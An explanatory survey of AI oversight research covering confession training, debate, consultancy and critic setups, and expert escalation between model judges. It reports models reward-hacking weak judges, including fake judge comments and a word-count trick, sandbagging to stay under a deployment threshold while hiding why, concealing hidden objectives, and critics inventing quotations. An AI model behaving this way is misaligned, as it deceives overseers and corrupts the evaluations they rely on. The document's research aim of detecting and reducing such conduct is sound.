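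### Separate rewards for the answer and the confession

A model may also detect a fault and hide it, because an answer that looks right can receive a higher reward than one that admits failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After answering, the model writes a confession that reports whether the answer met each objective. A reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

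A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike in DeepSeekMath-V2, the reward also doesn't depend on agreeing with the verdict on the answer. If a judge passes a flawed answer, the model loses no reward by pointing out the flaw, as long as the confession's grader accepts it.

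The clearest test was the word-count task, in which the model learned to fool a weak judge by writing the required number after each sentence. OpenAI deliberately used the same weak judge to grade the confessions. Yet when the model broke the word limits, the share of confessions that admitted it rose to nearly 100%. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had kept to the limits, so it wasn't just confessing every time.

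Barak and colleagues explain the difference with an example from programming. Suppose that on a hard problem, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that a false confession has a 50% chance of fooling its judge. An honest confession can show exactly how the trick worked, and if the judge has a better than 50% chance of confirming this, confessing honestly has the higher expected reward.

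An admission is easy to confirm because the judge only has to check one place. A judge that doesn't notice a sentence is the wrong length may still be able to count its words when told that the count is wrong. Meta-verification relies on the same advantage.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as gaming a test or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all responses, the proportion of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its responses and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

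OpenAI compared the model from a later, somewhat improved training run with the same model before confession training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to miss an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When it hadn't misbehaved, training changed little, because the untrained model rarely falsely reported misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

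### Why a denial is hard to check

The argument for honesty is much weaker when a fault is hard to see. If a model reports that nothing went wrong, the judge has no particular place to look, so checking the denial is as hard as checking the answer. A model can also report a trivial fault and omit a serious one, which the judge then has to find in the answer.

Whether a model earns more reward by admitting a fault or denying it depends on how likely the judge is to accept each. Suppose a judge notices a subtle fault only 2% of the time and misunderstands a complicated admission 10% of the time. A denial then succeeds 98% of the time and an admission 90%, so denial earns more reward on average. In the word-count task, by contrast, an admission was easy to make and confirm.

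A developer could respond by punishing false denials more heavily. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected admission earns 0, a denial in this example earns 0.98 − 0.02L on average, where L is the penalty for getting caught. Admitting the fault earns more once L exceeds 4. If the judge noticed only one such fault in 1,000, L would have to exceed 99. No penalty works if the judge never notices the fault, so the method depends on a judge that sometimes catches faults the model denies.

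Models may still be honest when lying would earn a higher reward, because training might make honest reporting a general habit that persists even for faults the judge can't detect. Researchers could test this with faults that they know about but judges can't find, such as ones they planted themselves.

### Faults the model doesn't know about

OpenAI found that almost all missing confessions so far came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. An incentive to be honest can't fix this, because a model that believes a wrong answer will sincerely report that the answer is right. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

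This limits what confessions can do in the conflicts that experts most need help with. A model that misread a theorem may have no reason to suspect a problem, unlike one that wrote "(12)" after a sentence it hadn't counted. A confession that reports no fault mostly rules out faults the model was aware of. To catch the rest, the model has to get better at checking, as Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tried to make it do.

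Confessions also seem better at reporting what a model did than why it did it. In one test, a model learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Its confessions did worse on this test after training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That motive is much harder for an expert to establish than the wrong answers, which can be checked against a key.

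The fixed format is another limit, since a model may answer honestly about the objectives it lists but omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its written reasoning can reveal such problems. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession, though in some tests the reverse was true. Barak and colleagues therefore see confessions and reasoning monitoring as complementary.

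### Practising on planted mistakes

Confession training needs a judge to score every report. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a simpler method in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true and gets an honest reply. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

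Learning to admit errors also made the model more candid in very different situations. In one test, it acted as a tutor with instructions to get the user's email address and keep that goal secret. Before training, it always denied having a hidden objective. After training, it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the conversations where it had none. Its answers to follow-up questions revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

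These results concern the model's willingness to disclose. The hidden objective was in its instructions, so it didn't have to discover the objective the way it would have to discover an error in its own proof. After training, the model still pursued the objective, about as successfully as before.

The method has a serious side effect: the training conversations also teach the model to give wrong answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 answers correctly. A model trained on planted errors got 48% of the questions wrong. When they instead used GPT-4.1's own mistakes as the wrong answers in training, the rate fell to 11%, close to that of the untrained model.

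However, the version trained on its own mistakes was much less honest in new situations. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. The version trained on planted errors admitted to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned correct ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, no better than without training. Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the model's belief in its mistakes explained this, but varying how strongly it believed them had little effect.

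The order reversed when the researchers showed each version wrong answers of the kind it produces itself and asked whether they were correct. The version trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of these answers, compared with 27% for the version trained on planted errors. Both rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. These rates cover only wrong answers, so the 47% may partly reflect a greater tendency to reject any answer, right or wrong. All the tests used GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run, but they suggest that a model's willingness to reveal a secret does not reliably indicate how well it recognises its own errors.

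## Does letting the producing model answer its critic help whoever decides?

A reply from the producing model may help whoever decides when the critic has reported a fault that doesn't exist. The model might point to a line of the proof that the critic overlooked, or show that the code handles the disputed input. But it can also write a convincing defence of a wrong answer, and whoever decides may not be able to tell that defence from a sound one.

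Researchers have studied such exchanges in three main formats:

- In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge then chooses between them. The researchers usually assign the positions, so one model has to defend a wrong answer.
- In consultancy, one model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge can often ask it questions. In many experiments, the researchers assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model defends an answer it chose itself.
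- In the proposer-critic format, the producing model writes an answer and argues for it, while a critic either agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

The proposer-critic format most closely resembles a real conflict over a model's answer, because the producing model defends the answer it wrote and the critic doesn't have to object.

### Judges who couldn't see the evidence

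In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best early evidence for this. The debates were about questions on science-fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote it to the judge, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

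| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

Debate probably helped because it gave evidence to a judge who had none. Each side had a reason to quote the passages that the other left out. A consultant defending a wrong answer had no opponent to do this, so the judge had to ask the right questions to learn about those passages. Khan and colleagues read the cases that human judges got wrong and found that the most common problem in consultancy was that the judge had failed to draw out the key quotations.

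This advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They also describe a 2024 Google DeepMind study that found smaller gains over consultancy in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge usually sees everything relevant. An expert checking a proof or a program normally does too, so the large gains on stories the judge couldn't read may not carry over.

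Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when models argue more persuasively. In one method, they sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate in debates, because the side with the correct answer benefited more, but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody argues against the consultant and those with the wrong answer benefited more.

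### Disputes with and without the replies

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested the proposer-critic format with judges that could see both the problem and the answer. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and produce the right grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model was both the producing model and the critic, and a weaker model was the judge.

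Each answer went through four procedures:

1. The judge saw only the answer.
2. In open consultancy, the judge also read two speeches in which the producing model defended the answer.
3. The judge saw the answer and the critic's opening assessment, with no speeches.
4. In the full debate, the judge also read two rounds of speeches by the producing model and the critic.

They measured the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. For correct answers, the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of answers the judge passes that are correct and R is the share of correct answers that it passes. The F1 score for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 65% of answers are correct, a judge that passes everything is 65% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.39.

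The table shows how many points macro-F1 gained (on a 100-point scale) when the judge saw a full debate rather than just open consultancy. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Producing model and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
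| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. The first gain depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judge. Their original prompt told the judge to treat the producing model's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

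Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and a judge that saw the critic's assessment scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The critic's verdict alone would therefore have been about as accurate as the judge's. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from seeing the critic's assessment. Every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the two pairings that didn't gain, so the gain depended instead on whether the critic was better at checking than the judge.

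The judges in those two pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken. After a full debate, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in only 31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 82% in consultancy. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study can't show whether either one alone would be enough.

A further test supports the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, macro-F1 rose from 69 to 81 in consultancy but stayed at about 84 in debate. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the more capable judge found on its own most of what the critic would have pointed out.

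### What the replies added

In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges did about as well with only the answer and the critic's opening assessment as with the full debate. The verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, macro-F1 was 84.6 without the debate speeches and 83.3 with them.

The logic test was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the speeches changed at most about 6% of verdicts, which limits how large that benefit could be. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, since a model judge can give different verdicts on the same material.

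The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the producing model's reply, because the procedure without speeches also left out the critic's later arguments. A misleading follow-up from the critic could have cancelled out the benefit of a useful reply. The rules also didn't let the producing model change its position, so the test excluded concessions, which might have helped the judge most. A defence is usually weak evidence, and a concession can be much stronger.

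Consultancy gave mixed results. On code, two speeches defending the answer raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 from 66 to 69 but lowered the gpt-oss-20B judge's from 79 to 78. On the logic puzzles, the producing model's explanations helped the judges recognise correct answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones.

More discussion occasionally did harm. In some code disputes, the producing model and the critic both rated the answer correct, and the judge agreed when it saw only the critic's opening assessment, but it reversed its verdict after the speeches. It tended to overrule both models with an invented counterexample, which often contained an arithmetic mistake.

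The critics in this study also gave the producing model little to correct. They mostly erred by approving wrong answers, and seldom made up objections to correct ones. A reply should matter more with critics like the code reviewers that rejected most of the correct programs they read.

A critic that is free to agree with an answer can also correct some of the false rejections that a reply might correct. Claude Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected many correct solutions to the logic puzzles. It then saw the assessment of a critic that was better at checking them, before the producing model had replied. The share of correct solutions that it accepted rose by 33 percentage points, while the share of wrong solutions that it accepted rose by 8.5 points.

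### Disputes that exposed faulty tests

The arguments can also help someone check the test suite. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. With debate, the judge passed 90% of the programs that had failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. The researchers traced this result to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions, though it had looked like a clear case of models talking a judge into accepting bad code.

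One task was to produce a series of dates, including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the tests. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

The researchers then had AI models read the debates alongside the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions. The models flagged problems in 646 of the tasks, or 57%. After further review, the researchers revised 768 tasks and removed four. These numbers may overstate how many tasks were seriously broken, because models did much of the reviewing and some of the revisions only added stricter tests. But the models independently flagged nine of ten faulty tasks that users had reported.

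### People who read debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied human judges who could easily start with a false belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

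Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not raise it, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study covers 507 human decisions, but these are split across five procedures. The debate percentages fit 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

The improvement is statistically significant, but at the end 53 of the 92 people were right, which isn't clearly better than the 46 or so expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the improvement could have come from people who guessed both times. The final difference of 9 percentage points between the debate and consultancy groups is also too small to be reliable with groups of this size.

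Other results in the study make a real benefit more likely. A separate set of participants read debates before discussing them in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading, although the rise wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The discussion added nothing. Participants who were more confident after reading a debate were also right more often. Across both experiments, 61% of those who read a debate chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

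Debate was less useful to model judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers hadn't given them any beliefs in advance.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models could already recall many of the facts, so they had less to learn than the people did. Gemma fell to about chance level, possibly because it was too weak to evaluate arguments from a much stronger model.

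The researchers also told some model judges to adopt a true or a false general belief. Debate tended to make Claude Sonnet 4 more set in that belief, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judges both to argue from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

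The human results are encouraging for debate, but they provide little evidence about whether a producing model should answer its critic. The judges weren't experts on the topics, and domain experts hadn't verified the statements. One debater had to defend a statement the researchers had written to be false, whereas a producing model normally defends an answer it arrived at itself. Nobody judged a version of the debate without the replies, so the benefit could have come entirely from reading one good argument on each side.

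### Replies during training

When a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, a model can learn to write answers that fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a critic prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the rewards. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

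They compared three procedures, in which the judge read the solution alone, the solution and a critique, or the solution, a critique and the producing model's reply. They trained the same model to play both the producing model and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The producing model's reward was r, its share of the votes, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

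MCC = (TA × TR − FA × FR) / √((TA + FA)(TA + FR)(TR + FA)(TR + FR)),

where TA and TR are the numbers of true acceptances and true rejections, and FA and FR are the numbers of false ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

With no critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The model learned tricks such as adding comments made to look as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. With a critic, the judge's MCC held up much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak as training continued.

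Comparing critique alone with critique plus reply isolates the reply's effect on training. With the standard judge, the reply did not help in preliminary runs, because the critique was already enough to keep the judge accurate. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The reply helped this weakened judge, whose MCC declined less, and the model solved more problems. A model trained with the weakened judge and critique plus reply was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and critique alone.

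One likely reason is that critics learned to bluff when the judge was weak and the producing model couldn't answer. They made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the model had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. A producing model can expose a made-up quotation by pointing to what it wrote. But the replies also increasingly tried to persuade with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The researchers saw the judge pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a reply, but they didn't measure how often the replies were correct.

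These results don't contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their models to win. Training under a reply rule can also change the solutions and critiques that models write, so a benefit in training doesn't mean that adding a reply to a single finished dispute will improve the verdict. Debate gave Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges no measurable benefit, with or without speeches, even though the speeches led them to check more. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 16% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the critic's opening assessment, and in 31% with the speeches. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 25% to 53%.

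Debate training needs word limits. In early runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every dispute, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by capping critiques and replies at 50 to 150 words, though a cap can also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as one told to attack, since both received more reward when the producing model lost.

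### Having someone else check the critic

A person who doubts a critique can ask another reviewer to assess it, much as meta-verification checks a judge's report. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people find it easier to judge critiques than answers. They recruited 32 university graduates and gave them sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, a person answered the question. At the second, another person read two answers and judged what was right. At the third, someone read the two answers and two critiques of them, then gave a final verdict.

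People became more accurate at each stage on all five sets of questions. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes. On Chinese reading comprehension, it rose from 72% to 79% and then to 84%, and the time fell from 18 minutes to 10.

Much of this improvement comes from having more people work on the question. Each final verdict at the third stage takes five people: two to answer, two to criticise and one to decide. Wen and colleagues therefore compared these verdicts with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The middle column of the results table shows the better of two votes, one among answers and one among critiques.

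| Questions | One person's answer | Best vote with equal effort | Verdict after reading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each set has 64 questions, so one question equals about 1.6 percentage points. The advantage over voting is therefore between two and three questions in mathematics and at most one in the other sets.

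Wen and colleagues also had people judge the work of AI models on harder questions, where the models did better than the people. On mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 63% of the time. People who read two of the model's answers were right 69% of the time. Adding the model's critiques of those answers raised that to 70%, and adding its critiques of the critiques lowered it to 66%. On English questions, people were right 67% of the time with the answers alone, 64% with the critiques added, and 72% with the critiques of the critiques added as well. Seeing the model's answers helped a great deal, but adding critiques had no consistent effect.

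The author of an answer never defended it in these experiments, but they are still relevant because they test the main alternative, which is to have someone with no stake in the answer check the critique. On this evidence, an independent check is about as useful as another opinion on the question itself.

### When a reply should help

A simple calculation shows what a reply has to achieve. Suppose a critic objects to an answer, and the judge would accept the objection if there were no reply. Let q be the chance that the objection is right. Let v be the chance that a reply persuades the judge to drop a false objection, and u the chance that it persuades the judge to drop a true one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reply improves the verdicts on average when

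(1 − q)v > qu, or v/u > q/(1 − q).

If 80% of the critic's objections are right, a reply improves the verdicts only if it is more than four times as persuasive against a false objection as against a true one. If only 44% are right, as in the earlier example of a 90% accurate model, even a reply that is equally persuasive in both cases would improve the verdicts, but so would ignoring the critic. The reply helps the judge tell whether a particular objection is right only if v is larger than u.

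Evidence the judge can check should raise v much more than u. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, the producing model can show the output for an empty list. If the program does crash, the model cannot honestly give that reply. Khan and colleagues used verified quotations for a similar purpose in their debates, and they warn that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could simply make up a different story. Better wording can make any reply more persuasive, so it may raise u as much as v.

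He, Lyu and Fung (2026) show in *Dancing in Chains* that a model can be trained to word its replies to critics more persuasively. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer reviewers' comments on scientific papers by first working out the reviewer's attitude and main concern, then planning a strategy, and then writing the reply. Three people with experience of reviewing for AI conferences rated replies to 100 comments. They gave the trained model 9.3 out of 10 for persuasiveness, compared with 8.1 for the model before training and 8.7 for GPT-4.1.

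The training data left out comments that called for new experiments, so that the model wouldn't learn to invent results. The model therefore learned to make a stronger case from evidence already in the paper. This can help a reviewer who has misunderstood something. However, the raters scored attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, not whether the reviewer's comment was right, so we can't tell from the results whether the training raised v more than u.

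Rebuttal Bench, a test from Meta, comes closer to measuring whether a judge can tell the difference. It is unrelated to He and colleagues' training data, which has almost the same name. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent built the test under human direction from public peer reviews, including those of eLife and Nature Communications. A model reads a reviewer's objection and the authors' reply, then decides whether the reply resolves the objection. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 out of 100, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 43.5.

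These scores suggest that even strong models often misjudge replies, but the scores are rough. The test has only ten tasks, and the agent revised it repeatedly to make it harder for Muse Spark. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on an easier version built with less human direction. Peer review is also an imperfect standard, because a reviewer may accept a weak reply to end an argument or reject a sound one out of stubbornness.

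A reply can also concede the objection. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings and revised them in response to a critic. Another Claude model split the critiques into 332 demands and found that the proposer had conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and ignored 3%. The first round of criticism changed the explanations far more than the next four rounds combined, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that the critic's first assessment matters most.

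Nobody knows whether those concessions improved the explanations, because the true biological mechanisms were unknown. Some may have been sensible corrections, while in others a model may have given in to a false objection. If a producing model concedes too easily, it and the critic could appear to agree on the critic's mistake, and the person deciding might never learn that they had disagreed.

None of these studies had experts decide the same disputes with and without the producing model's reply. The human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues weren't experts on the questions, and the graduates in Wen and colleagues' study worked on general exam questions. In the study by He and colleagues, experienced reviewers rated the replies but weren't asked to decide who was right. An expert may be better at spotting an empty reply, and may also need the reply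 less if they have already seen that the objection is false.

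## Which conflicts should go to an expert, and what should the expert see?

An expert with little time should check the answers where a check is most likely to change what happens next. An invented example shows how a model's self-check and a judge's verdict can help find those answers.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 850 are correct. When it checks them, it accepts 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 850 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 727 correct answers and 150 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 27 wrong ones. The same method gives the counts for the other three combinations of verdicts.

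| Verdicts | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 754 | 27 | 4% |
| Only the model accepts | 144 | 63 | 44% |
| Only the judge accepts | 56 | 18 | 32% |
| Both reject | 46 | 42 | 91% |

The two conflict groups make up a fifth of the answers but contain 81 of the 150 errors, and they are also where the right decision is least certain. Without an expert, it makes sense to use the answers that both the model and the judge accept, which is a mistake in 4% of cases, and to discard those that both reject, which is a mistake in 9%. Using an answer that only the model accepts is a mistake in 44% of cases. A hundred expert checks would therefore prevent about 44 mistakes in that group and about four among the answers that both accept.

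Conflicts aren't always the best cases to check, though. If the model were 98% accurate and the acceptance rates stayed the same, only 8% of the answers that only the model accepts would be wrong, and only 5% of those that only the judge accepts. The model and the judge would agree in rejecting about ten answers, and roughly half of those would be wrong, so by the same reasoning as before, the expert should start with those ten.

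The best use of an expert also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose using a wrong answer is ten times as bad as discarding a correct one, as it might be in medicine. In the original example, it would then be best to discard every answer in the conflict groups unless an expert had cleared it. Checking an answer that both the model and the judge accept would be worth more than half as much as checking a conflict, compared with only about a tenth as much when the two mistakes are equally bad.

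### Errors that cause no conflict

The model and the judge may tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose the judge still accepts 30% of all wrong answers, but 45% of those the model accepts. About 40 errors then pass without a conflict, up from 27, and the conflict groups contain 54 errors instead of 81. Among answers that the model rejects but the judge accepts, only about one in ten is now wrong, a much smaller share than before.

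The number of conflicts doesn't reveal this problem. It falls from 200 to 173, but it would also be about 173 for a 92% accurate model whose errors were independent of the judge's. To estimate how many errors the model and the judge share, an expert has to check a random sample of the answers that both accept. If the expert checks 100 of them and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 23 of the 767 answers that both now accept.

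Experts also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most where wrong answers are rare. Suppose an expert misjudges 3% of answers and checks all 754 that the model and the judge both accept in the original example. The expert would reject about 26 wrong answers and 22 correct ones, so nearly half of the apparent shared errors would be the expert's own mistakes. When an expert rejects an answer that both had accepted, a second expert should therefore check it without knowing the first expert's verdict.

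*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how often several judges oppose the same human verdict. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Three inexpensive judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons. All three opposed the human vote in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if the judges disagreed with voters independently of one another.

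The judges weren't necessarily wrong in those cases. Each comparison had only one user's vote, and if that user chose the worse response, every good judge would disagree with the vote. Han and Kim caution that their data can't separate such noisy votes from a bias that the judges share. They also combined the votes for each pair of AI systems to find which one people preferred overall, which averages out much of the noise. Of the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference, all three judges were wrong together on only one. Noisy votes therefore probably explain a substantial part of the 15.8%.

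Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for n judges with correlation ρ gives the same figure:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share.

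Even when judges agree, it may be possible to pick out the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested a risk score called SCUR on cases where at least 80% of the judges agreed. SCUR separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than the other methods tested. A score like this could help an expert find more of the errors that judges share, but estimating how many remain requires a random sample.

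### Escalating the cases a judge is unsure about

Another way to choose cases is by the judge's confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each allowed verdict. JEV is 277 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, the strong judge in their main comparison. JEV's verdict stands if its confidence, meaning its highest probability, is at least 0.9. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is final.

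In most of the tests, JEV judged which of two answers was better. It judged each pair in both orders, and the rule used the average probabilities. The researchers fixed the 0.9 threshold before testing it on 1,610 pairs from the benchmarks RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. They then ran the rule live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, with stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

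| Test | JEV alone | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | JEV and GPT-6 together | GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Both benchmarks | 90.9% | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| New hard questions | 76.1% | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The rule escalated 31.5% of pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's mistakes. But an expert in place of GPT-6 would have had to make 507 checks. A more practical scheme might let the stronger model settle the uncertain cases and send only some of the remaining conflicts to a person, but Li and colleagues didn't test a final human review.

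A member of the team reviewed disputes between the two judges, GPT-6 and JEV, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. An author decided some cases that a language model had flagged for another look. On JudgeBench, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV in one, and the other 11 were indecisive. On a sample from RewardBench, they sided with GPT-6 in 17 of 29 and with JEV in five. Expert review would have added little on the JudgeBench disputes, because trusting GPT-6, the stronger judge, would have given almost the same result. Checking a sample of disputes first would show whether one judge is nearly always right.

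The same review also covered cases where both judges contradicted the benchmark's label. A sample from HaluEval, which tests whether an answer fits the evidence supplied with it, had 26 such cases, and in 24 of them the evidence did not support the label. A label is therefore well worth checking when both judges contradict it.

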